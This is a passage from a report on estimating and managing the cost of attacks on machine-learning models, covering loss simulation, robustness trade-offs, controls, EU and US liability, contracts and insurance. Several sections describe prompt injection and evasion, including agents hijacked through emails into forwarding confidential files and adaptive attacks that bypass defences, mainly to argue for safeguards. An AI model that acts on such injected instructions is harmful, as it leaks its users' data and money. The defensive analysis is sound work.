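The average of the four is still €1.17 million, but only one is above €1 million. If all four were equally likely, the chance of losing more than €1 million in a year would fall from 5% to 1.25%, and when such a loss happened, it would be almost €3 million.

A Monte Carlo simulation covers the whole range of possible values, not just the extremes. For each of 10,000 simulated years, it randomly generates either an episode or no episode. If there is an episode, it draws a duration and a number of attempts from the issuer's ranges and calculates the loss. The average loss across all the years is the expected annual loss. When the results are sorted from smallest to largest, 5% of the years are worse than the 9,500th result.

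The size of the increase in attempts and its duration shouldn't always be drawn independently. If the issuer notices a flood of attempts quickly, a 15-fold increase will tend to last one month and a fivefold increase five months. The average loss across those two cases is €770,000. If instead the most skilful fraudsters both attack more often and hide for longer, the likely cases are a fivefold increase for one month, which loses €190,000, and a 15-fold increase for five months, which loses €2.95 million. Their average is €1.57 million. Jackson and colleagues note that some FAIR-style models treat such quantities as independent or nearly so. They discuss Bayesian networks as an alternative, in which the modeller specifies the links between causes and gives each link its own probabilities. These networks handle dependence better but need many more estimates from experts.

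Running more imaginary years makes the arithmetic more precise but doesn't improve the ranges that someone typed in.

### The $1.6 million ransomware figure

Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks*, used Monte Carlo simulation to estimate that one organisation would lose about $1.6 million a year from a ransomware attack on a machine learning system. Ransomware doesn't need to fool a model, so this figure isn't the annual cost of adversarial attacks, although the paper's title makes it look that way. Malik and colleagues also applied their method to evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, but the $1.6 million doesn't include losses from those.

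The simulation also showed that losses could be unusually large, which isn't apparent from the average. A company that uses the paper's method should replace the paper's figures with its own.

### Harm without a price

A hospital can use all of this arithmetic without putting a monetary value on harm to patients. To set the threshold, it needs only the ratio between the harms of the two errors. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that with a calibrated model, one can adjust the threshold whenever this ratio changes. If doctors decide that missing a cancer is as bad as 50 unnecessary biopsies, the threshold is 1 in 51, as it was for the bank.

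The ratio is a moral judgement, so the hospital should record who made it. The hospital should also be careful about adding prices later, because they can imply a value that nobody meant to set. If an accountant enters €200 for an unnecessary biopsy, the ratio implies a loss of €10,000 for each missed cancer.

The hospital can express its annual estimate as a number of patients. Suppose it thinks that each year there is a 4% chance of an attack that causes two extra missed cancers and a 1% chance of one that causes 40. The average is 0.48 a year, or about one extra missed cancer every two years. The hospital should give its managers both this average and the 1% chance of 40 missed cancers, because the average alone makes the risk seem tolerable. It should list the cost of rechecking scans separately, in euros.

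The hospital could also set a limit in advance. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn partly from the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, that treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefits. For example, the hospital might accept no more than a 1 in 200 chance a year of an attack that causes more than ten extra missed cancers. The model in this example would exceed that limit, so the hospital would reject it regardless of how much it saves.

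An army can do the same with missions. If a commander knows that an attack will probably reduce the number of supply convoys arriving on time from 19 out of 20 to 17, the commander can decide whether to send a spare. If one harm has two effects, such as a lost vehicle that costs money and delays a rescue, the report should show them separately.

### How good are the frequencies?

The least reliable number in most of these calculations is how often attacks happen, for the reasons given in the section on incidents. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) adds that attackers change their behaviour faster than anyone can update the usual statistics. According to *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025), the standard databases of software weaknesses don't record how often AI models fail.

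Ordinary cyber incidents offer a rough comparison. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) analysed public records of incidents from 2008 to 2024 and estimated that a typical organisation has a 9.3% chance of at least one significant incident a year, and a financial company 6.8%. The card issuer above assumed a 25% chance of just one kind of attack. That looks high, but the Cyentia figures include only incidents that became public, and a bank would rarely announce an extra €90,000 of card fraud. The issuer's assumed 5% chance of a large episode is more doubtful.

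A company can also draw the wrong conclusion from its own history. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK*, show how simple statistics can make companies that spend more on security appear to suffer more break-ins, probably because companies with the most to steal both attract more attackers and buy more protection. Likewise, a bank with a robust model may face many attacks because it has a lot to steal, not because the model attracts them.

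Rare, very large losses make averages unreliable too. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites an analysis of more than 12,000 cyber incidents that found an average cost of $6 million and a median of $170,000. A company that asked a few others what they had lost would therefore probably hear numbers far below the average. Carrier Management (2025) reports on a study of 10,402 insurance claims in which large companies made 2% of the claims but accounted for more than half of the costs. The Cyentia Institute puts the median loss at almost $3 million and an extreme loss at $32 million. The two medians differ by a factor of about 17, partly because they cover different years and collections of incidents, and perhaps also because small losses seldom become public. A company that uses a published figure should check which incidents it covers.

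Past data are least useful for predicting an attacker who reacts to the defence. According to Jackson and colleagues, FAIR was designed for human attackers with fairly stable habits and works poorly when AI rapidly makes a weakness easier to exploit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) addresses this by separately estimating how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm. The paper covers crimes committed with AI rather than attacks on AI systems, but the card issuer did something similar when it assumed ten times as many attempts, which multiplied its estimated loss by 13.

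### Can experts forecast losses?

When data are scarce, companies ask experts. An expert is calibrated if predictions they make with 90% confidence come true about 90% of the time. INFORMS (2016) describes a method by the consultant Douglas Hubbard that aims to teach calibration. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) points out that nobody knows how long the effect of such training lasts.

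Experience is a poor basis for choosing the experts. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2014), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, surveyed 271 people on cyber security questions with known answers. Neither experience nor confidence in one's own expertise was significantly linked to calibration. Agreement with the other experts was significantly linked to it, but the correlation of about 0.41 leaves most of the differences in calibration unexplained.

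*Bias and noise in security risk assessments* found clear signs of overconfidence among security professionals who assessed realistic cases. The professionals also committed the conjunction fallacy, judging a detailed scenario more likely than a broader one that includes it. For example, "a gang poisons our model through a supplier in March" can't be more likely than "someone poisons our model", but it is easier to picture. Vivid scenarios in a workshop may therefore raise the estimates.

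Experts can also disagree about what a test result means. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups estimated how much AI models would help cybercriminals, given how well the models solved hacking puzzles. One group considered success at hard puzzles a significant advantage and gave higher probabilities than the other. Some experts also made different assumptions about the scenario without stating them. The card issuer could avoid some of this by telling its experts exactly which attack, which customers and how many months to consider.

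Direct evidence on forecasts is thin and mixed. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) reports on a public competition held on the forecasting website Metaculus. On yes-or-no questions, the crowd's accuracy score was about 50% better than usual for the site, and its forecast was on the right side of 50% for 28 of 31 questions. But the answer to 30 of the 31 was "no", so always answering "no" would have been right more often. On the five questions that asked for a number or a date, the kind a loss estimate has to answer, the crowd scored about 50% worse than usual, though that is too few questions to prove much.

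The Cyentia Institute tested its forecasts of how likely incidents are by hiding recent data from its model and comparing the predictions with what happened. The institute's *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* reports that the results stayed within the predicted ranges, although the model missed a steep rise that began in June 2022. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) found that the categories businesses normally use to group incidents were too rigid to forecast the size of losses well, and that categories based on an incident's impact worked better.

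Language models may eventually replace some of the experts. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of simulated experts predicted how well AI agents would score on three cybersecurity tests. When GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulated the experts, the predictions were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. But the panels had other agents' scores on the same tests, and a company estimating its losses from a new attack has no comparable data.

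None of these studies tested whether calibrated experts can forecast what attacks on AI will cost a company. Calibration training probably helps people set ranges that reflect their uncertainty, but they still won't know how many fraudsters will learn a new technique next year.

### Better than no number?

According to *Modelling cyber risk*, Rohan Amin, then head of information security at JP Morgan, called estimates of a bank's loss from a particular cyber event "at best, a guess". The FAIR Institute partly agrees. In its *What Is Calibrated Estimation in Cyber Risk?*, FAIR's creator, Jack Jones, argues that the aim is to reduce uncertainty, since a precise estimate can still be wrong.

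A card issuer that makes no estimate and does nothing about the new attack is still acting as if the loss will be small, but nobody can see why. Once the three-month assumption is written down, the head of the fraud team can object that her staff stopped the last wave in ten days. If she is right, the large loss falls from €1.17 million to about €130,000.

The issuer can also update its probabilities over time. Suppose it considers a 10% and a 40% yearly chance of an episode equally likely, which gives the 25% above. Two years then pass without an episode. The chance of that was 81% if the lower figure is right (0.9 × 0.9) and 36% if the higher one is (0.6 × 0.6). The probability that the lower figure is right therefore rises from 50% to 69% (81 ÷ (81 + 36)), and the estimate for next year falls to 19%. This works only if the issuer would have noticed an episode. A report of a successful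 attack on another bank should raise the estimate again.

Changing one assumption at a time shows which number to investigate first. If the model blocks 70% of attacked payments instead of 60%, the issuer's expected annual loss falls from €76,500 to €55,500. The expected loss is €41,400 if the chance of a large episode is 2%, and €135,000 if it is 10%. Repeating the robustness test would therefore narrow the estimate less than finding out how quickly fraudsters share a new method and how soon the fraud team would notice.

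## When is a model that is harder to fool worth its cost?

A robust model usually makes more mistakes than a normal one when nobody is attacking it. Its owner pays for those extra mistakes every day but gains only when an attack comes. Raff and colleagues, whose review of famous cases appeared earlier, put this trade-off into a formula with five quantities:

- A, the accuracy of the normal model
- p, the share of inputs that are attacks
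- z, the accuracy given up for robustness
- c_n, the cost of an ordinary error
- c_a, the cost of a successful attack.

They assume that every attack fools the normal model, and that the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on honest ones. The two models then cost the same when

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z).

On each side, the first term is the cost of errors on honest inputs and the second is the cost of attacks. Collecting the terms in z gives the largest sacrifice of accuracy worth making:

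z = c_a p A ÷ (c_n(1 − p) + c_a p).

For a normal model that is 95% accurate, three cases give very different answers:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Cost of an attack, compared with an ordinary error | Largest acceptable sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | The same | 0.95 points |
| 1% | 100 times as much | 47.7 points |
| 0.01% | 100 times as much | 0.94 points |

An error count confirms the first row. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 are attacks, and all of them succeed. The normal model also misjudges 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. That makes 595 errors, the same number that a robust model with 94.05% accuracy would make.

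A cost ratio of 100 is plausible. Raff and colleagues point out that a lender can often recover money from an honest borrower whom it approved by mistake, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. In the second row, however, even a coin toss would be cheaper than the normal model on a yes-or-no decision. If an ordinary error costs one unit, the errors over 10,000 decisions cost 9,950 units with a coin toss and 10,495 with the normal model. When attacks are that common and that expensive, the normal model shouldn't decide alone, whether or not a robust one is available.

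Readers checking the paper should start from its first equation, shown above, because the next one lacks a z and a later one has a minus sign where a plus belongs. Raff and colleagues also write that robustness helps most when the normal model is least accurate. Their equation implies the opposite, because a more accurate model would get more of the attacked inputs right.

### The cost of building it

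Raff and colleagues cite a cost of $40 to $100,000 for training a normal model, and say that a robust one can easily need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. At 100 times, training would cost $4,000 to $10 million, and a company that retrains every quarter would pay the difference four times a year. These figures rest on sources from 2018 and 2019.

Let D be this extra cost divided by the number of predictions. If both kinds of error cost the same amount, c, the robust model pays only if

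c(pA − z) > D.

Suppose an error costs $10, 1% of inputs are attacks, and robustness lowers accuracy from 95% to 94.5%. The robust model then saves an average of 4.5 cents per prediction. If it costs an extra $200,000 a year, a company that makes 10 million predictions a year gains $250,000, but one that makes a million loses $155,000. If robustness lowers accuracy by more than 0.95 points, the robust model's errors cost more than the standard model's, so the company loses money however many predictions it makes.

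### When the assumptions fail

Many attacks on normal models fail. If costs are equal, the acceptable sacrifice is then p times the difference between the attack success rate and the ordinary error rate. In the experiment mentioned earlier, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, the first row of the table becomes 0.01 × (0.33 − 0.05), or 0.28 points instead of 0.95.

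Robust models also fail more often under attack than the formula assumes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust image models with normal ones. The most robust model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was right on 78.8% of unaltered pictures but only 62.1% of attacked ones. The median normal model was right on 82.6% of unaltered pictures, 3.8 points more than the robust model. By the original formula, with equal costs, this robust model is worth having once 4.6% of inputs are attacks. Using its measured accuracy under attack raises that to 5.8%. Both figures assume that attacks always fool the normal model.

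The hardest assumption to correct is that attackers don't adapt. NIST (2025) describes one research team that got past 13 published defences by designing a new attack for each. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defences for language models. A buyer should therefore ask whether the testers designed their attack for this defence. If they only reused old attacks, their result probably overstates how robust the model is.

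Attackers can also adapt by finding an easier trick. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) measured the least effort needed to change a phishing website so that it gets past a detector. The median was two units for both a simple model and a more complex one, because the same easy changes worked on both. Prohibiting the most common changes made some sites impossible to disguise, but the others were no harder to disguise than before. A company facing such attacks should look for these easy changes before it pays for a better model.

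### How much accuracy does robustness cost?

NIST names three kinds of defence against evasion that have remained effective: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. Formal verification proves that no change to the input within a set limit can alter the model's answer. All three trade some accuracy for robustness and need more computing. Vassilev tells organisations to accept that they can't maximise both accuracy and robustness, and to set priorities for each use.

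Image models that are harder to fool are substantially less accurate. Bunzel found that the ten most robust models in each of four tests were on average 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate than the median normal model. Older or weaker designs can account for part of such a gap, but when Bunzel compared robust and normal models of the same design, the average gap was still 4 to 14 points. The gap has been narrowing. The average robust model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, the year of the newest models in the study.

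Bunzel suggests that a 2-point loss in accuracy may be an acceptable insurance premium, while a 10-point loss may make a model unusable. The break-even formula shows that whether either loss is acceptable depends on how common attacks are and how much they cost compared with ordinary errors. If 1% of inputs are attacks and they cost no more than ordinary errors, a 2-point loss is twice the break-even level. If they cost 100 times as much, even a 10-point loss is well below break-even.

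### Lenders may pay less

Credit models seem to lose less accuracy. Adversarial training slightly raised the AUROC of Baviskar's model on unmanipulated data, from 0.735 to 0.743. It raised the score under attack by the same 0.008, so it appears to have improved the model generally more than it protected it against attacks.

Niewzwaag and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy in the most complex of their three models. Training it on one kind of attack raised its accuracy on honest applications from 82.4% to 84.6%, but the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%. Across roughly 62,600 loans, the model trained on the attack wrongly flagged about 2,300 fewer good borrowers and missed about 920 more defaulters. It leaves the lender worse off than with the original model if missing a defaulter costs more than about 2.5 times as much as turning away a good customer.

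A lender could undo much of this by moving the cut-off between approving and rejecting, because the AUROC hardly changed (0.905 before training, 0.901 after). The mixed training described earlier did better. It lowered the share of defaulters caught on honest data by only 0.9 points, to 75.0%, and raised the share caught under the DeepFool attack from 50.5% to 75.6%. On those figures, mixed training catches more defaulters overall than ordinary training once about 3.5% of defaulters use such an attack. It did not help against the cruder attack that pushes values to their extremes.

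These results may not carry over to other lenders. Only a fifth of the training data was attacked loans, and a different share might reduce accuracy more. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of research on data in tables, describes the poor balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy as a key limitation of adversarial training. A lender can find out by training both versions on its own loans, which costs little for a model this small.

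### Other ways to stop the loss

A robust model acts on only one of the five links between an attack and a loss. Other controls act on other links and have their own costs.

| Control | Link it breaks | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 2: the model errs | More ordinary mistakes, if accuracy falls |
| Fewer automatic decisions | 3: someone acts on the error | Slower answers |
| Human audit of samples | 4: harm follows, by ending a run of attacks sooner | Little, apart from some follow-up questions |
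| Signed training data | 1: the attacker reaches an input | Almost none, though updates may take longer |
| Limits on queries | 2, by making a working attack harder to find | Delays for heavy users, less detailed answers |
| Narrower permissions for AI agents | 3 | The agent does less and asks more often |
| Second independent check | 3 | More false alarms and some delay |

A company can let its model make fewer decisions automatically. One commercial detector of phishing pages sends the pages it is unsure about to security analysts. According to NIST, researchers examined 4,600 of these pages and found 100 that someone had altered to evade detection, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring. At two minutes a page, reviewing them all would take 153 hours, or about an hour and a half for each altered page. The analysts would not see pages the model confidently judged safe, so a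 company should also send them cases where a mistake would be very expensive.

Raff and colleagues suggest restricting who can get a prediction, for example by requiring a credit card to sign up. This breaks link 1. It works if getting past the barrier is harder for an attacker than fooling the model, but it will also drive away some honest customers.

**Human audit of samples.** An audit estimates the share of decisions that are attacks, which is the most important input to the break-even formula, but it can't recover money already lost. In the earlier example, an audit of 3,000 decisions found no attacks, which put the share below about 0.1%. At 0.1%, the most accuracy worth giving up is 0.095 percentage points if the two kinds of error cost the same, and 8.6 points if an attack costs 100 times as much. The audit takes 500 hours at ten minutes per decision, and it needs repeating because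 the share of attacks may change from year to year.

**Signed training data.** The signatures described earlier should cover each item's label as well as its content. Attackers can still submit a doctored picture that gets a correct label, or take a job as a labeller. Raff and colleagues note that both methods affect only new data, so the developer can go back to an earlier clean version. Having several people label each item makes a dishonest labeller less effective, but the developer has to pay all of them.

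A model's owner can limit how many queries each account makes. With a limit of 100 a day, an attacker who needs 1,000 queries would take ten days with one account but only half a day with 20. The owner can also return only a decision, without the model's confidence score. NIST describes attacks that need only the decision, so this slows attackers but doesn't stop them. Honest customers also lose the scores, which they may use to set their own cut-offs. Neither measure helps much against an attacker who develops the attack on a different model.

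**Narrower permissions for AI agents** matter most for prompt injection, because no training method reliably prevents it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are "inherently confusable". He recommends safeguards outside the model and highlights the rule that when a model reads something from an outsider, its privileges should drop to that outsider's. An agent that reads suppliers' emails could then draft a payment but not send one.

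The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to the news site The Record. An agent also can't ignore all outside content, because a summary of a web page has to depend on the page, as *APEX* (2026) points out. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a compromise called CaMeL, in which one model sees only trusted instructions and another, without privileges, reads the outside material. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the permissions its current task requires, and asking a person to approve actions that are serious and hard to reverse. Limiting approval to those actions keeps interruptions down. These measures won't stop a hijacked agent from writing a misleading summary, since the agent is allowed to write summaries.

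A second check helps most when it misses different attacks from the first. Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if the same attacks beat both, 10% still do. A check that uses different information, such as a phone call to the supplier or a payslip from the employer, is therefore better than a second similar model. Niewzwaag and colleagues likewise advise lenders to verify important fields against outside sources. However, adding a check also stops more honest users. If each check wrongly stops 2% of them, the two together stop almost 4%.

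### One shop, four choices

Each of these controls reduces the value of the others, because an attack that one stops is no longer there for another to prevent. Suppose an online shop's model judges a million refund claims a year with 95% accuracy. One claim in 100 is an attack. An ordinary error costs $10, and a successful attack costs $50.

The shop could buy a robust model for an extra $100,000 a year. It would be 93% accurate on honest claims, and 38% of attacks would still succeed, matching the error rate of the best ImageNet model under attack. The shop could instead refuse instant refunds to new accounts, which would stop 80% of attacks and cost $100,000 in delays and lost goodwill.

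| Choice | Ordinary errors | Attacks | Cost of controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | $495,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $995,000 |
| Robust model | $693,000 | $190,000 | $100,000 | $983,000 |
| Normal model with the rule | $495,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $695,000 |
| Robust model with the rule | $693,000 | $38,000 | $200,000 | $931,000 |

The robust model barely pays for itself when the shop has no other protection. Once the rule is in place, adding the robust model makes the shop $236,000 worse off. The ranking of these options would change if the rule drove away enough good customers, or if attackers learned to let their accounts age before claiming. A company should therefore price the simple controls first, then use the share of attacks that remains as p in the break-even formula.

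Some companies, such as the anti-virus makers discussed earlier, have no simple control to try. For such cases, Raff and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the specific problem, which they say can produce a stronger defence at lower cost than general methods. They give malware detection as an example.

### Accepting the risk, or not using the model

*Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) lists four ways to deal with a risk: reduce it, transfer it, accept it or avoid it. The measures above all reduce risk, and the next section covers transferring it through contracts and insurance.

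Accepting a risk makes sense when the next control costs more than it would save and the company could survive a bad year. With its rule in place, the shop still expects to lose $100,000 a year to attacks. If a further check would save $50,000 of that but cost $80,000, the shop should accept the $100,000 loss. It should also record that it expects 2,000 successful attacks, and reopen the decision if an audit finds many more.

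The break-even formula compares averages, so a company facing a rare but ruinous loss may sensibly spend more on protection than the formula would justify. The formula also doesn't account for who is harmed, which matters more for a hospital accepting a risk of missed cancers on its patients' behalf than for a shop risking its own money.

Avoiding the risk means not using the model, or not using it for that job. David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after all precautions, it may not be a good use for a language model. A clear example is an agent that reads email from strangers and can pay any account without approval. Its owner can keep the agent but remove its ability to make payments, which prevents the worst outcome and preserves most of the convenience.

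Having staff review all million claims by hand at $2 each would cost the shop $2 million, before counting their mistakes. That is about twice the total cost of the unprotected model, so the shop should keep its model. A hospital or an army may decide against using a model even when it is cheaper, if one successful attack could do irreversible harm and no check outside the model would catch the attack in time.

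## Who ends up paying under law, contract and insurance?

A company that can't remove a risk may be able to pass on some of the cost. If a criminal fools its model, the company might have to compensate its customers, then recover part of the money from a software supplier and part from an insurer. Sometimes the customers bear the loss and the company pays nothing. Managers therefore need to know the total loss, how much of it would stay with the company, and how long any recovery would take. If an insurer will take three years to pay €2 million, the company has to cover that amount in the meantime.

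### The EU's security duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require credit models, some medical devices and other high-risk systems to resist manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, makers must, where appropriate, take measures against poisoned training data, tampered components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. The article covers inputs designed to make a model err, which ought to include hidden instructions, although it doesn't name prompt injection.

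The EU AI Act covers accidental faults and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes the same distinction. Proof that a model can handle blurred scans therefore doesn't show that it can handle scans altered to deceive it.

The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A bank is the provider of a credit model it builds, but normally not of one it buys. The Act also requires providers to state in the instructions how robust and secure the system was in testing, and a buyer can rely on that statement in a later dispute.

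The delay that the Commission proposed in 2025 is now law. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Machinery is now handled separately, and the Commission must write equivalent rules for it that apply by the same date.

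The duty does not apply to systems already in use when it takes effect unless their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A lender could therefore keep using a credit model from November 2027 for years without having to comply. Redesigning the model to make it more robust might bring it under the Act, which could discourage the lender from improving it.

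A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and none of this money goes to the victims. For smaller companies the limit is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €100 million risks at most €3 million.

### Compensation for injury, but not for lost money

Victims can get compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet. Liability is strict, so claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not that anyone was careless.

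According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), poor cybersecurity can make a product defective, and the manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker who exploited the weakness. Courts can also order a company to hand over evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. These rules could decide a case about a poisoned medical model, because a patient has no other way to find out what was in the training data.

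Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, including physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Stolen money isn't covered, as the French news site ActuIA points out in *Agents IA* (2026). In the earlier example of a shared hospital model, a patient whose cancer the poisoned model missed could claim from the manufacturer, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of rechecking 15,000 scans.

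Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude this liability, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Some buyers will also take it on without meaning to. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). This could include a start-up that buys a model, fine-tunes it and resells it.

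The old product liability rules still govern older products, so they will run alongside the new EU directive for about ten years, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Each country must also write the directive into its own law. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Spain was still at an early stage in October and that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December.

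According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, since September 2026 Italian courts have been able to presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, and victims have been able to claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive separate liability rules for AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In the UK, the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, has proposed strict liability for software but won't report until late 2027.

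American law is less settled on this point. According to Foley & Lardner's *Prompt Injection* (2026), it is unclear whether a company that fails to test for prompt injection would face a claim for negligence, for product liability or under legislation that does not yet exist.

### Fines and announcements

A leak of personal data can bring a fine under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The maximum for inadequate security is €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher, for breaking a basic principle such as confidentiality. A company with a turnover of €2 billion therefore faces maximum fines of €40 million and €80 million, though these are not estimates of its expected losses.

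The company that decides why and how to use the data is usually responsible for protecting it, even when the vulnerable model belongs to a supplier. The company may be fined, and people whose data leaked can claim compensation. In many European countries, the company can't insure itself against the fine.

Companies listed in the US may have to tell investors about an attack. The federal securities regulator, the SEC, requires them to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important.

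Fooling a model doesn't always clearly count as a cyber incident. The definition in eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity* requires an "unauthorized occurrence" that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or information. It includes systems the company uses but doesn't own, so a rented language model can count. Tricking an assistant into forwarding confidential files to a stranger seems to meet the definition. Disguising fraudulent card payments so that a fraud model approves them is harder to classify, because every payment came through the normal channel.

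The SEC may soon change this rule. It is reviewing its disclosure requirements almost line by line, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* names cybersecurity as a possible target. Five financial trade associations have asked the SEC to withdraw the rule or narrow it considerably (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026).

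Regulators can also pursue suppliers over what they promise. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also demanded their marketing materials, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

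A demand for documents doesn't mean either company broke the law. But the FTC can sue over deceptive claims, and it has acted against companies that didn't take reasonable steps to secure customers' data. A supplier that advertises its chatbot as impossible to manipulate is taking a legal risk, because NIST's proof about guardrails implies the claim is false.

### What the supplier's contract leaves out

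Suppliers usually write the contract and use it to limit their own liability. A typical contract doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are correct, excludes indirect losses such as lost sales, and caps liability for other losses at the previous 12 months' fees. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at 12 months' payments or $100, whichever was greater. If a company pays €60,000 a year for an assistant and an attack costs it €900,000, it can recover at most €60,000 under a 12-month cap, or about 7% of its loss.

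Banks write such clauses too. JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the customer, according to ActuIA.

A large customer can often negotiate better terms:

| Subject | What to ask for | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | A warning within a fixed number of hours, including about attacks on other customers | A clause limited to "unauthorised access" may leave out prompt injection |
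| Audit rights | Test results with the threat model, and permission to run one's own attacks | Standard terms often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Indemnity | A promise to pay if the customer's own clients sue over a security failure | The liability cap may apply to the indemnity as well |
| Fallback service | An older model or a manual process during an outage | The older model may have the same weakness |

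An indemnity is worth only what the supplier can pay. If the seller of the shared malware detector described earlier had promised to indemnify all 5,000 customers for their $250 million loss, most of them might still have received nothing.

The AI Act gives some help to a provider that buys components for a high-risk system, because the supplier must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. The 2026 amendments allow fines for breaching this duty. Matheson likewise advises makers of medical products to secure access to the information they would need to investigate a safety problem.

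A small business that rents a model from a big laboratory will probably have to accept the standard terms. It can still limit its possible losses by restricting what the model may do.

### Insurance when nobody broke in

Few older policies mention AI. Insurers call any protection they give by default "silent AI" cover, because the policy neither promises it nor rules it out. Several kinds of policy might pay after an attack on a model, but each has gaps:

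| Policy | What it might cover | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | An intruder poisons training data or steals records | The model made a mistake, but nobody broke in |
| Crime | A criminal tricks the company out of money | The wording requires a hacked system or a deceived employee |
| Professional liability | A client sues over bad advice or service | No professional made the mistake |
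| General and product liability | The model's error injures someone or damages property | The victim lost only money |

Gaps in cyber insurance matter most for evasion and prompt injection. National Law Review's *Client Alert* expects cyber coverage to be clearest for data poisoning and hacks that expose private information, but warns that policies may exclude model failures and bad output. For example, if a fraudster gets a loan by submitting a carefully worded application through the lender's own form, the lender's insurer can argue that the loss is an ordinary bad loan, which cyber insurance doesn't cover.

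Removing human review can also weaken insurance cover. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of an AI note-taker that invents an important detail, after which a patient is misdiagnosed and dies. If a doctor read the note and missed the error, this is ordinary malpractice and the professional liability policy should pay. If the note triggered a prescription automatically, whether the policy pays depends on its exact wording. A hospital that removes the doctor's check to save time could therefore make an attack more likely to cause harm and the insurer less likely to pay for that harm.

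Directors' insurance may pay if shareholders sue managers for ignoring known weaknesses or exaggerating a product's security, but it generally won't cover customers' losses.

### The new exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, published three exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for harms such as defamation, and CG 35 08 applies to products and completed work. The exclusions are optional (Jones Day, *“A-Eye” On Coverage*, 2026), so a company would need to check whether its insurer has added one.

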